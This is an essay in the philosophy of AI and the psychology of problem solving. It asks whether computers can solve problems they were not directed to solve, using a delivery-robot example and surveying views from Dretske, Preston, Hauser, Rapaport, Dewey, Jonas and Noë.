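# Whether computers can solve problems they were not directed to solve

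## What counts as a problem, and what it means to be directed to solve one

Whether a computer can solve a problem that nobody directed it to solve is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, and it draws on the psychology of problem solving. The question is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, but could originate nothing. People who agree on what a machine did still disagree about whether it solved a problem, some because they use the words "problem", "solve" and "direct" differently, and others because they differ about what sort of thing can have a problem.

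Three cases involving a delivery robot illustrate the differences. In each, a pharmacist loads medicine into a small wheeled robot and gives it the address of a clinic across a river. Reaching the clinic is the robot's mission, a goal that someone else gives to a system, usually without the steps for reaching it.

1. The open route. The pharmacist names no route. The robot computes one from its map and drives it.
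2. The closed bridge. A barrier stands across the bridge on the robot's route. Neither the designers nor the pharmacist anticipated the closure, which makes it an unforeseen obstacle. The robot gets to the clinic some other way.
3. The leaking pipe. On its way the robot passes a gas pipe with a leak. The leak does not hinder the delivery, and nobody asked the robot to look for leaks. It is an unassigned problem, one that forms no part of the mission.

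The phrase "not directed to solve" applies to all three cases but means something different in each. On the open route, the pharmacist specified the goal but not how to reach it. The designers wrote the route-finding program, so they directed it to find routes in general, though nobody directed it to find this one. At the closed bridge, the order to deliver presumably covers getting round whatever is in the way, as it would for a human courier, but nobody anticipated this obstacle. With the leaking pipe, nobody specified even the goal.

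Many disputes come from confusing these cases. An enthusiast notices that a navigation program has picked a road its designers had never heard of, and concludes that computers solve problems nobody set them. The example shows that a computer can find means nobody specified, but leaves open whether it would ever adopt an end of its own. A sceptic makes the opposite mistake, arguing that because the robot would roll past the gas leak, it solved nothing at the bridge either.

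How much direction a machine had also depends on whether we describe the event as a single occurrence or as a kind of event. Many designers foresee that roads get blocked, and write a routine that marks the blocked road on the map and computes a new route. If the map shows a second bridge, that routine can handle a bridge closure, even though no designer foresaw that a particular bridge would close on a particular day. The case is harder if the only other way across is a ferry that no routine covers. Similarly, if the designers of the robot that found the leaking pipe had fitted a gas sensor and written a rule to alert the fire service above a certain reading, looking for leaks would have been part of its job. A story about what a machine did is therefore weak evidence that it acted without direction until we know what its designers had provided for.

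### A want, a lack of knowledge, and a someone

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the earliest problem-solving programs and offered them as theories of human thinking. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they wrote that a person confronts a problem when the person wants something and does not immediately know what series of actions would get it. A problem therefore requires three things: a want, a lack of knowledge, and someone who has the want and lacks the knowledge. A man who cannot pick locks does not have a problem with locks if he has no door to open, or if he wants to get in and has the key in his pocket.

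The robot fits each part of the definition awkwardly. It stores a destination, but it is debatable whether that amounts to wanting something. It has no route when the pharmacist enters the address, but it has a program for producing one, which may or may not count as already knowing how. The definition refers to a person, but Newell and Simon did not reserve the word "solve" for people. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes their standard for psychology, which was that explaining how people solve a problem requires writing a program that can solve it.

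In an earlier definition, the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that a problem arises when "a living creature has a goal" and does not know how to reach it. Singh (2021), in *Affordance Based Framework of Human Problem Solving*, quotes the passage from the 1945 English translation and counts it among the most cited definitions in the field. Read literally, it excludes the robot, which is not alive. But Duncker's German text of 1935, which Funke (2004) reproduces in *Denken und Problemlösen*, is more guarded. It says that a problem arises in this way "for example" (*z.B.*), which leaves room for problems that arise otherwise. It also puts the verb "know" in quotation marks, which perhaps lets in animals that do not know things in the full human sense. Moreover, there were no problem-solving programs in 1935 for Duncker to exclude. His phrase "living creature" is therefore weak support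 for the view that machines cannot have problems, and that view needs a separate argument.

Some researchers doubt that any definition of "problem" is adequate. Singh finds it troublesome to group everything people call a problem, from a missing shirt to global warming, under one heading, because what counts as one varies with the person and the situation. In *Problem Solving and Situated Cognition*, Kirsh (2008) attributes a more radical view to the situated approach in cognitive science, which studies thinking as part of concrete activities and settings. On this view, "problem" does not name a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how people sort things, and what people call a problem depends on how they talk within a given activity. If so, part of the disagreement about computers is about a word, but two people who stopped using the word "problem" could still disagree about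 whether the robot wants anything.

### Problems and exercises

Duncker added that thinking is needed when obvious operations will not lead from the given situation to the desired one. This separates a problem from an exercise, a task for which the solver already has a working procedure.

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that psychologists have often used, can be a problem or a routine task, depending on what the player knows. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Most newcomers make false starts. A player who has learned the trick moves everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the rest on top of it, treating each smaller stack in the same way. With three disks this takes seven moves, and the player doesn't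 need to think about any of them.

The field's technical vocabulary can hide this. Kirsh observes that in Newell and Simon's theory "problem" and "task" are interchangeable, and that expertise in the theory affects how a solver searches and reasons but not what the task is. A newcomer and an expert therefore face the same problem in the technical sense, but by the 1972 verbal definition only the newcomer has one. Someone who says a program "solved the problem" may mean only that it performed the task.

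In the classical theory, the task does change with the solver's abilities. Kirsh gives the example of an obstacle in the path of several animals. It poses one problem of movement for a four-legged creature, another for a two-legged one, and a third for a snake, even if they all want to get to the same place. A flying drone carrying the same medicine would have no problem at the closed bridge. So a problem is relative to the solver's abilities and knowledge, and we can't say whether the bridge is a problem without specifying for whom.

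The Gestalt psychologists offered one way to tell a problem from an exercise. As Ohlsson recounts, they studied cases where people and animals fail at first and succeed later. The early failure showed that the problem was unfamiliar. Success without trial and error showed, they argued, that the mind had contributed something beyond past experience. Their behaviourist opponents held that a creature in a wholly unfamiliar situation can only act at random, which leaves no room for problem solving as a real process. By the Gestalt criterion of early failure, the closed bridge is a better candidate for a problem than the open route, since the robot's original plan fails there. The second criterion, success without trial and error, is harder to apply, because an observer would have to know what the designers had already put into the program.

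The open route also raises the question of what "already has a procedure" means. For a child who knows long division, dividing 8,192 by 32 is an exercise even if the child doesn't yet know the answer, because the procedure is sure to produce it. Many route-finding programs are likewise sure to return a route if the map contains one. By that standard, finding the open route is an exercise for the robot, though it might well be a problem for a pharmacist new to the town.

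However, this standard can exclude real problems. A woman who has locked herself out tries the back door, then the windows, then the neighbour with the spare key. She is also following a procedure of a sort, which is to try likely things until one works, but she still has a problem. The difference seems to be that long division is guaranteed to work if done correctly, whereas trying likely things can fail. If so, a robot that got itself onto the ferry without a routine guaranteed to get it there would have dealt with a problem rather than an exercise.

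### Three senses of "encounter"

Saying that a robot "encountered" a problem can mean three things. The robot may run into an obstacle, as a ball does when it rolls into a wall. It may register the obstacle, so that an internal state carries the information that the way is blocked and the robot's later behaviour depends on that information. Or the obstacle may matter to the robot, because being stopped is bad for it or frustrates something it cares about.

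Each of these can occur without the other. A robot that receives a radio message about the bridge before it sets out registers the closure without running into anything. A man asleep in a house filling with gas has not registered the gas, but it matters to him a great deal.

Connecting a representation to the world, which Kirsh calls registration, takes more than a sensor. He gives the example of a shopping mall map with no "You are here" mark. Tracing a path between two points on the map is easier than working out where one is standing and turning the path into steps through the building. Kirsh distinguishes registration from framing, which is deciding what is relevant. He considers the two arguably the hardest part of solving a problem, and both he and Singh object that the classical theory explains only the search that comes after them.

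At the bridge, the robot's camera picks up red and white stripes. They become relevant to the mission only when the program connects them with the stretch of road that its planned route crosses. That connection reveals a discrepancy, a mismatch between what the system expected and what it observed. Recognizing the leaking pipe as a problem requires a further connection, between the gas and danger to the people in the street. A robot with a gas sensor might log a high reading and drive on because nothing in its program makes that connection.

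It is also unclear what would count as solving the leak. The robot might notify the gas company, warn the residents, or stay put and block the road, and nobody has told it which of these is enough. Psychologists call such problems ill-defined. Kirsh compares solving them to the work of a painter in front of a blank canvas, who largely makes up the problem while working on it. Newell and Simon built their theory on games and puzzles with strict rules and a definite solution, and expected to extend it to ill-defined problems later. Kirsh judges that efforts to do so have mostly failed.

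The third sense, mattering, is where opinions differ most. A late delivery matters to the patient and to the pharmacist, but we cannot tell from a description of the robot's task whether it can matter to the robot. *The Problem with Problems* makes a version of this point about the standard formal descriptions in artificial intelligence, which consist of a starting state, a goal state and the available actions. The paper argues that such a description gives a puzzle and not a problem, because nothing in it shows what is wrong with the starting state. The researcher knows the reason, but the machine has no access to it. The description can be exactly the same whether the robot is carrying medicine to the clinic or an empty box.

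A designer could try to answer that complaint by adding to the program a statement that the patient will get worse without the medicine. The robot could then use this reason, for instance to choose a fast route over a cheap one. But someone who thinks nothing matters to a robot need not change their mind, because the added statement is about what matters to the patient.

### Awareness, tools and agents

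The word "awareness" is similarly ambiguous. Functional awareness is having information about one's situation available to guide action and report, whether or not anything is felt. A robot that turns back from the barrier and messages the pharmacist about the closure has a modest amount of it. Phenomenal consciousness is being in a state that feels like something, as smelling gas does. Saying that the robot "was not aware of the problem" may deny either of these, and evidence about the robot's behaviour bears much more directly on functional awareness than on phenomenal consciousness.

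A tool is something whose activity people credit to its user. For example, they credit a hole in the wall to the carpenter, not the drill. An agent is something people credit with actions and goals of its own, though they disagree about what justifies doing so. Computer scientists also use "agent" more loosely, for almost any program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The delivery robot is an agent in that loose sense, but this does not settle whether the robot or the pharmacist should be credited with the delivery.

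### Four positions

Most people who disagree about the robot hold one of four positions, or some mixture of them.

- Computers are tools, and the people who design and use them solve the problems, at the closed bridge as much as on the open route.
- Only a being with needs, for which things can go well or badly, encounters problems, so the robot can run into the barrier and register it without having a problem.
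- A problem is a gap between a goal and the means already known for reaching it, and any system that closes such a gap has solved a problem, whatever the system is made of and whoever supplied the goal.
- Machines can solve problems that people state for them, but the step still missing is recognising that there is a problem to solve, which makes the leaking pipe a better test than the bridge.

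## The view that computers are tools and their users solve the problems

A pharmacist who totals prices on a calculator will say that she added them up, and she gives the calculator no more credit than she would a pencil. People who regard computers as tools talk about every computer this way. They can accept that a navigation program found a shorter route than any driver knew and still deny that it solved a problem. Their claim is about what kind of thing a computer is, so a better program would not change their view.

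### Symbols that mean something only to us

The American philosopher Fred Dretske defended the view in *Machines and the Mental* (1985), but he rejected the easy argument that computers cannot really solve problems because they feel nothing. He pointed out that nobody thinks a man incapable of love because he can't do differential calculus. He thought the fact that computers don't feel love or suffer indigestion was no better a reason to deny that they solve problems.

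Dretske (1986) also thought that the view had to hold for the simplest sums. If any computer can really add, he warned, we have no reason to think that the remaining barriers between minds and machines will last. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, he therefore argued that computers do not even do arithmetic. He distinguished what agents do with instruments from what the instruments do. A computer manipulates electrical impulses, and this counts as addition only because people have assigned numbers to the impulses.

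Some circuits have a high output voltage only when both input voltages are high. If engineers read a high voltage as "true", such a circuit computes "and". If they read a high voltage as "false", the same circuit computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are. Nothing inside the circuit determines which function it computes.

Symbols of this kind, like ink on paper, have derived meaning, which exists only because people interpret them. John Searle reached a similar conclusion with his Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters.

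Dretske went on to say what would give a symbol meaning for the machine itself. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, explains Dretske's answer with the word "dog". The word means dogs to a person because the sight and sound of dogs can bring it to mind. A computer can store the statement that all dogs are animals, but no dog has ever caused it to produce the symbol. Dretske therefore required some of a machine's symbols to be actual signs of the conditions they stand for. A desktop computer that gets all its information from a keyboard fails this test. A delivery robot seems to pass it, because a barrier in front of its camera causes the internal state that stands for a barrier.

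However, Dretske did not think that sensors were enough. *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (Beckermann, 1989) quotes passages in which he also requires that the meaning of an internal state help to explain what the system does. Dretske imagines a dog that the police have trained to sniff luggage for marijuana. When the dog smells the drug, its brain enters a state that reliably indicates marijuana, and this state makes it wag its tail. A person who smells marijuana might wag a finger instead. In both cases the internal state means that marijuana is present. According to Dretske, the fact that the state means this helps to explain the person's movement but not the dog's, and he thought machines were like the dog in this respect.

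Dretske held that a meaning can cause things, though this may seem mysterious. He compared a meaning to the difference in weight between a basketball and a bowling ball, which is an abstract relation but can still tip a balance. In his example, a doorbell's ring means that someone is at the door because rings are correlated with visitors. A person who has experienced this correlation comes to respond differently to the sound, so the correlation that gives the ring its meaning has shaped the response.

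Beckermann objects that this story also fits dogs. He imagines a dog called Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. Hasso learns the correlation and runs to the kitchen at the sound, so by Dretske's account the meaning of the bell explains what he does. Beckermann then supposes that the owner starts ringing the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. He acts on what he takes the bell to mean, and Beckermann thinks people do the same. If so, Dretske's second requirement, read strictly, disqualifies people as well.

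By Beckermann's own standard, a system understands a symbol if it associates the symbol with the state of affairs it stands for. Hasso's varied behaviour shows that he does this. If the kitchen door is shut, he may jump out of a window and come back in through the garden. If he isn't hungry, he may stay on the sofa. Beckermann sees no obstacle in principle to a machine meeting this standard. The machine would need sensors that put it into a particular state when a particular condition holds, and it would have to learn to enter the same state when it encounters the symbol.

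Dretske should therefore judge a robot by how it came to respond as it does. If its engineers noticed that striped barriers mean closed roads and wrote a rule to that effect, the robot's response reflects what they knew. A robot that learned from failed trips that it cannot drive past striped barriers is closer to the person with the doorbell. In correspondence, Dretske allowed that an artifact could acquire meaning of its own, but not that it could have such meaning when it was first made.

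### The product without the activity

John Preston, a philosopher at the University of Reading, bases his argument for the tool view on what machines are for. In *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?*, Preston (2012) distinguishes an activity from its product. He calls a device a replacing-technology if people use it to get the product of an activity that only people could formerly perform, without that activity taking place. A washing machine, for example, produces clean clothes without the scrubbing that people used to do at a washtub. On his account, computers likewise give people the products of calculating and reasoning without any calculating or reasoning taking place.

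Preston thinks that an accident of naming has obscured this. When the mathematician Alan Turing laid the foundations of computer science, a "computer" was a person who performed computations. If engineers had called the new machines "electronic digital machines" (EDMs), we would now think of EDMs as devices that computers use. So we can conclude little from the word "computer", although the machines would have worked exactly the same under the other name.

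Preston offers two explanations of why people nevertheless describe computers as thinking. One is that computers produce results that used to require human thought. The electronics that manage a car's engine also compute, but they replace no intellectual work, so nobody is tempted to say they think. The other is that most people don't know how a computer works, and a full mechanical description would be too long to use. Preston concludes that Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, is at most a convenience when people apply it to computers. He adds that people apply only a few psychological words to computers. They may say a computer is "waiting for" an instruction, but they don't seriously say that it hopes or regrets anything.

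The idea of a replacing-technology fits best where a computer does something people once did by hand. Preston excludes from this category machines that produce what no number of unaided people could, such as a nuclear explosion. Some modern computations are so long that no number of clerks could finish them in time to be useful, and it is not obvious what human activity they replace. Preston could reply that they replace calculation, and that only the amount is new.

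In *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Alva Noë applied the tool view to Watson, an IBM computer that beat human contestants at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. According to Noë, Watson answered no questions and took part in no competition. He compared it to a clock, which doesn't know what time it is but which people use to tell the time. In the same way, he argued, people used Watson to play *Jeopardy!*.

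That Watson's engineers didn't know its answers in advance is a poor argument against Noë. A clockmaker doesn't know what time it will be when the owner looks at the clock, and nobody concludes from this that the clock knows. Noë's comparison is weaker when users never learn of the problem a machine solved, because people who tell the time with a clock look at it and learn the time. It is harder to say that someone did something with a machine if they never found out that it needed doing.

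This difficulty affects Preston's view less, because his view doesn't require the user to have done the work. He accepts that people compute with computers, but suggests treating even that claim with some skepticism. If the activity has been replaced, perhaps nobody performed it. A householder whose flooded cellar drains by itself overnight no longer has a problem, but nobody solved it. Anyone who calls computers tools has to choose between saying that the users solve the problems and saying that, with a good enough tool, the problems go away without anyone solving them.

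### The pocket calculator

Hauser tested the view on his pocket calculator, which he called Cal. He argued that calculating is thinking and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. Most people accept each premise on its own but reject the conclusion. Since the argument is valid, they have to give up a premise or show that a word changes meaning within the argument.

Hauser considered four features that Cal might lack: consciousness, autonomy, intentionality (being about something) and unity. For each, he held that a test for thinking is unacceptable if it implies that people don't think, or that we can't tell whether they do, in cases where we know well enough that they do.

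He first used the rule against the objection that Cal isn't calculating because there is nothing it feels like to be Cal. He replied that nobody can verify that another person has such feelings, so if we relied on consciousness to decide who thinks, we would have to doubt that other people think, and we don't. This reply shows at most that we don't check for consciousness before we say that something thinks. Consciousness might still be necessary for thinking, and we might assume that other people are conscious because they are so much like us.

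The objection from autonomy is that computers can only do what we tell them. Hauser replied by asking how people know that they are free. If they know it by introspection, nobody can tell whether anyone else is free, and if introspection is no evidence, they can't be sure that they are free either. A critic would have to show that some human acts are free in a strong sense and that no act of a computer could be, and Hauser had no idea how anyone could do that.

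*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) includes an exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, who commented on an earlier version of the essay in 1991. Rapaport pointed out that calculators do things their programmers did not intend. On many of them, a user can raise a number to a power by entering it, pressing the multiplication key and then pressing the equals key repeatedly. The manual often doesn't mention this, and it may simply follow from the way the program works. In a sense, then, a calculator can do more than anyone directed it to do. But a chair can also serve as a ladder, whatever the carpenter intended, and people don't credit the chair with solving the user's problem.

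Hauser thought that Dretske had a better argument about intentionality than Searle, because Dretske named something observable that computers lack, namely direct links to the world. But Hauser doubted that meaning requires these links. A person blind from birth can know that fire engines are red and that red is a colour. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she could neither see nor hear. Rapaport notes that she still had causal contact with the world through touch.

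Numbers are a harder case for Dretske, since nobody perceives them. Hauser suggested that the most Dretske could require is the ability to count, and someone cut off from all outside sensation could still count their own breaths. If that is enough, Cal needs only to count key presses or repetitions of a step in its program. Rapaport replied that Cal can't count key presses, but he thought Cal had a sufficient link to numbers anyway, because its buttons and display connect numerals to internal states that serve as numbers. Neither addresses Dretske's further demand that a symbol's meaning help explain what the machine does with it.

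The objection from unity is that a mind is a whole, so something whose only ability is arithmetic doesn't really have that ability either. Hauser asked readers to imagine a laptop, Sparky, running a program that calculates by the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can do other things. Anyone who makes this objection has to say which other abilities are necessary, and why.

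Rapaport answered that "thinking" has a weak and a strong sense. Something thinks in the weak sense if it has at least one mental ability, and in the strong sense if it has all or most of them, roughly enough to pass for a person in conversation, as the Turing test requires. He considered it true but unexciting that Cal thinks in the weak sense, and he denied that it thinks in the strong sense. Cal lacks, among other things, the ability to provide its own input, or in Rapaport's words "to set its own problems", and the ability to interpret its own output. He believed that a computer with a suitable program could do both.

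Hauser denied that "think" had two senses. He argued that a person may have many more mental abilities than a calculator without the word changing its meaning, just as Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass but both contain water in the same sense. He added that a standard based on the Turing test would exclude his cat, even though she knew where her food bowl was and often wanted to go out.

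Rapaport imagined a calculator that can only add 2 and 3. Hauser's reasoning seems to commit him to the awkward conclusion that this calculator thinks. Rapaport then imagined a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. He was tempted to draw the line for thinking between devices that run programs, like the calculator, and static texts, like the cardboard.

Rapaport also considered whether the person using Cal does the calculating. He rejected this because he thought anything that carries out a procedure for calculating is calculating. If he worked through Cal's procedure by hand, he would be calculating, so Cal is too. Dretske would not accept this, because he thinks Cal carries out an arithmetical procedure only under our interpretation. But those who hold the tool view still have to explain what the user contributes. Someone who adds on an abacus moves the beads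 and carries the tens, whereas someone with a calculator presses a few keys. Rapaport described a person who never learned to add but can follow instructions for using a calculator. That person adds by pressing the keys, but can truthfully say they don't know how to add. Rapaport wondered whether it would be better to say only that adding is going on.

Even if Hauser is right, he has not shown that Cal solves problems, since a sum is only an exercise for it. His argument matters here because Dretske needed to deny that machines even add, and many people will find it easier to believe that a calculator adds than to accept Dretske's theory of meaning.

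### From mechanical parts to a thinking whole

Another of Preston's arguments would apply to any computer, however advanced. It starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on a tape divided into squares. At the lowest level, the machine scans a square, registers the symbol there, and erases it or writes another. These operations are purely mechanical, so Preston concludes that they are not intentional. Human actions also have parts, but these are simpler actions that are still intentional, such as cracking an egg when baking a cake. A more powerful computer would perform more mechanical operations, and Preston holds that no number of these can add up to a thought.

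But a brain also has mechanical parts. A neuron fires when the signals reaching it pass a threshold, and it doesn't intend to fire any more than a Turing machine intends to write a symbol. If nothing that works by mechanical operations can think, people can't think either.

Preston could answer that cracking an egg is a step in baking a cake, while the firing of neurons only makes the baking possible. This seems right, but it also supports the case that computers solve problems, because the switching of transistors likewise makes a route search possible without being a step in it. A step would be something like comparing two roads and discarding the longer one. Preston would deny that the computer really compares anything, but he can't infer this from the fact that transistors are mechanical, because cracking an egg depends on neurons that are just as mechanical.

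Preston might say that his comparison is fair, since scanning and writing symbols are steps in a computation. But human computers, the clerks who calculated by hand, also read symbols on paper and wrote others in their place. Preston would say that even these small steps are intentional when a clerk performs them but not when a machine does. The difference must therefore lie in something else about the clerk, such as understanding the numerals or wanting to finish the sum. Preston's argument about parts does not identify what that is, and he needs something like Dretske's account of meaning to explain it.

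Rapaport draws a comparison with life. People once thought that living things contained a vital spirit, and now understand life as very complex chemistry. An amoeba is alive although none of its molecules is. He also notes that any computation breaks down into basic operations that a program puts in sequence, chooses between or repeats. If human thinking is a form of computation, it breaks down in the same way, but that is a large assumption and the comparison with life doesn't establish it. The comparison does show that a whole can have a property that all of its parts lack, so Preston needs a further premise to conclude that a whole made of mechanical parts doesn't think.

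### The verdict on the delivery robot

The tool view fits the open route most naturally. The pharmacist wanted the medicine to reach the clinic and used a robot to find the way and carry it, much as she might have used a map and a bicycle. The designers deserve credit for the route-finding method. Preston could add that nobody worked out this particular route, because using the robot replaced working it out.

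Noë would presumably say that the pharmacist used the robot to get round the barrier at the closed bridge, even though she may have been serving another customer at the time and never have heard about the bridge. Similarly, a man whose mousetrap worked while he slept can say in the morning that he caught a mouse, but it is less natural to say that he solved a problem during the night. Preston's version avoids this difficulty by saying that the medicine arrived without anyone having solved the problem of the bridge.

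Dretske's argument leads to less uniform conclusions about the same case. If a desktop computer plans the detour from a closure notice that somebody typed in, its symbols have only derived meaning, and its users deserve the credit. The robot's camera connects its symbol for a barrier to actual barriers. If its engineers also fixed how it would respond, the robot is like the dog that sniffs luggage. But if it learned from its own trips what a barrier means for the road ahead, Dretske's reasons for calling it a mere tool are much weaker.

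The leaking pipe is different because no user is trying to find leaks. If the robot logs a high gas reading and drives on, it is like a gauge that nobody reads. If it alerts the fire service because its designers gave it a rule for doing so, the designers have used it to detect the leak, as people use smoke alarms to detect fires. If it raised the alarm without any such rule, a defender of the tool view could treat the alarm as a lucky side effect of the program, like the calculator's undocumented way of raising numbers to a power. That explanation would be harder to believe if the robot went on to warn the residents, block the road and check whether anyone had come.

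## The view that only beings with needs encounter problems

Some philosophers would deny that the delivery robot had encountered a problem, even if it warned the residents about the gas and stayed until help came. Such a robot would be hard to call a mere instrument, but they hold that an obstacle is a problem only for something that can fare well or badly, and that a robot cannot. When a tree falls across a stream, for example, the water backs up and eventually flows around it. The tree is not a problem for the stream, though it may be one for a salmon trying to get upstream to spawn.

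### Dewey's unsettled situations

The American philosopher John Dewey gave this view much of its vocabulary. In *Logic* (1938), he traced inquiry to the behaviour of living things. An organism is usually in a settled relation with its surroundings. When something disturbs that relation, the organism searches until it has restored it, as a hungry animal looks for food and eats. In people, the disturbance takes the form of doubt and the search becomes inquiry, which ends in a belief if it succeeds.

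Dewey defined inquiry as the controlled transformation of an indeterminate situation into a unified one. Hogan (2008) explains in *The Imaginative Character of Pragmatic Inquiry* that inquiry begins with a vague irritation that interrupts the person's habits, before there is a problem. Suppose a woman comes home and senses that something is wrong in her kitchen. It takes her a moment to realise that it is a smell, and longer to decide that the smell is gas and not the drains. By then she is already, in Dewey's phrase, "well along in inquiry", because how she conceives the problem determines what evidence she looks for. If she had decided it was the drains, she would have inspected the sink instead of looking for a gas leak.

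Dewey wrote that a problem must be felt before it can be stated, but he did not mean a private feeling. Brown stresses in *The Concept of "Situation" in John Dewey's Logic and Philosophy of Science* that a situation is the whole context in which someone perceives and acts. Dewey held that we are doubtful because the situation is doubtful, and he considered doubt pathological when nothing in the situation calls for it. The woman's trouble therefore includes the gas and the closed windows as well as her unease.

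This account supports Kirsh and Singh's complaint that the classical theory explains only the search and not the work before it. The complaint alone doesn't exclude computers, since a better program might do some of that earlier work. Dewey's further claim, that a situation is unsettled for a living thing, would exclude them.

John Dewey made this claim most directly in *The Supremacy of Method*, a chapter of the Gifford Lectures he published in 1929. He defined mind as "response to the doubtful as such" and wrote that no inanimate thing responds in this way. It makes no difference to a stone if a blow turns it to powder. An organism's acts have to prepare the conditions for its later acts, or it dies. He concluded that desire, purpose and choice have no meaning unless something is at stake.

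The robot at the closed bridge is a harder case than a stone because it does several of the things by which Dewey recognised thinking. It stops, examines the conditions and holds back from acting until it has compared the alternatives. Dewey also insisted that thinking is a kind of observable behaviour and that his theory brought in nothing hidden. In animals, such cautious behaviour goes together with having something at stake, so he had little reason to say whether the behaviour or the stakes mattered more. The robot shows the behaviour but has nothing at stake, so a follower of Dewey who emphasises the behaviour could accept that it met a problem, while one who emphasises the stakes could not.

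### Metabolism and the source of needs

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of biology, argued that an animal has a stake in what happens around it because it needs things from outside itself to exist. He contrasted animals with engines. Fuel passes through an engine and leaves the pistons and cylinders in place, whereas an animal builds its body out of what it eats and constantly replaces the material. An engine still exists when it is switched off, but an animal must keep going to exist at all. Jonas applied this contrast to the feedback machines of his day, arguing that a torpedo that corrects its course towards a ship serves a purpose without having one of its own.

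The American philosopher John Haugeland put the complaint more bluntly in 1979, when he wrote that computers don't "give a damn". He was discussing language, and he thought that nobody could properly understand ordinary stories about folly or shame without caring how their own life went. *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a later interview with Haugeland and Pagondiotis, discusses responsibility as the defining feature of human intelligence. Responsibility includes deciding between what one is told to do and what one ought to do, and giving up a theory that observation contradicts. This standard is much stricter than Jonas's. A bee needs nectar but has no theories to give up, so anyone who thinks a hungry bee has a problem has reason to prefer Jonas's standard.

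Researchers in the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that minds grow out of the self-maintenance of living things, have turned Jonas's idea into requirements for an artificial agent. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) thought that a robot must move about and sense the results of its movements for the world to mean anything to it, but that this was not sufficient. They thought the features that matter to the task must also be significant from the robot's perspective, not only the designer's.

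They proposed two requirements. One is constitutive autonomy, which means that a system's own processes produce and sustain it, as a living cell makes the membrane that holds it together. The other is adaptivity, which the enactive theorist Ezequiel Di Paolo developed. An adaptive system can detect when it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and acts to move away from them.

A candle flame shows why self-maintenance is not enough. The flame melts the wax that feeds it, so to some extent it keeps itself going. But when the wax runs low, nothing in the flame changes to get more, and it can't be said to cope well or badly before it goes out. A cell that runs short of sugar and switches to another food, by contrast, is responding to a threat. Barandiaran and Moreno likewise hold that metabolism may explain where purposes and norms come from, but that adaptivity also requires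 a subsystem that regulates the rest and is partly decoupled from it.

Not everyone who starts from self-producing systems reaches this conclusion. *Living systems* compares enactivism with the older autopoietic theory, which studies the same exchanges between organisms and their surroundings, and argues that these exchanges do not justify the enactivists' talk of purposes. This objection is serious because the view depends on getting from "the cell acts in ways that keep it alive" to "staying alive is good for the cell". We make the same step easily with a dog, perhaps because we think dogs suffer, but it is less obvious that anything is good for a cell. A defender could define what is good for a self-maintaining thing as whatever keeps it going, but an opponent could as easily define what is good for a machine as whatever helps it reach its goal.

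### Noë's creatures of disturbance

Alva Noë, who said that Watson no more played *Jeopardy!* than a clock tells itself the time, drew on Jonas in *Rage against the machine*, a 2024 essay in *Aeon*. Noë claims that computers don't do anything, not even compute, though people can solve problems with them. He calls the human animal "a creature of disturbance" and compares our condition to having a pebble in the shoe. The irritation makes us change what we are doing so that we can carry on. Without disturbance, he writes, there would be no goals, tasks, games or consciousness.

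Noë thinks people take machine minds seriously because they have accepted too simple a picture of human activity, and he traces that picture to Alan Turing. In the game Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Noë objects that typing replaces speech with text, which a computer can process. Speech depends on bodies and circumstances, and he thinks nobody can specify it formally. He also objects that a game with fixed rules and a clear result replaces the rest of human exchange.

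Noë says Turing also left out part of what games are. They are contests that expose the players' weaknesses, and a child at a chess tournament may be so anxious that she feels sick. Noë regards this anxiety as part of the game, not a side effect.

Noë's longest example is the piano, whose design determines which notes and intervals a player can produce. Beginners struggle to adapt their posture, hands and feet to it. Noë thinks people make music because they struggle with the keyboard and push back against it, and that if they could simply conform to it, they would become player pianos. He also sees this in conversation, where speakers misunderstand each other, ask what a word was supposed to mean and demand a better one, and so change the language while using it. He calls this mixture of doing something and contending with how to do it "entanglement".

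Computers, by contrast, make moves "in the spaces opened up by our concerns". He writes that they have no concerns of their own and invent no new games or language. He accepts that painters did not invent painting either, and that nobody creates from nothing, but he argues that people always resist some of what they are given rather than merely absorbing it.

Noë's target is the claim that machines think. Applied to problems, his reasoning would go roughly as follows:

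1. An obstacle is a problem for something only if it frustrates a concern of that thing's own.
2. Only something for which things can go well or badly has concerns of its own.
3. Nothing goes well or badly for a computer.
4. Therefore, no obstacle is a problem for a computer.

The argument depends mainly on the first premise. The second is close to a definition of "concern", and many people would accept the third for existing computers. But if a goal supplied by somebody else were enough for having a problem, the barrier would be a problem for the robot even if the second and third premises were both true.

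Noë supports the first premise by arguing that the goals we ascribe to computers are really ours. In an earlier column, *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017), he wrote that a self-driving car's intention to avoid an obstacle is only something its makers designed it to do, whereas even the most primitive organism at least seems to have interests of its own. However, where a goal came from doesn't settle whose goal it is. Natural selection gave animals their hunger, and parents give children many of their ambitions. An ambition becomes the child's own when she starts to care about it. Noë therefore needs to show that a machine could not come to care about a goal in the same way, and pointing to its designers doesn't show this.

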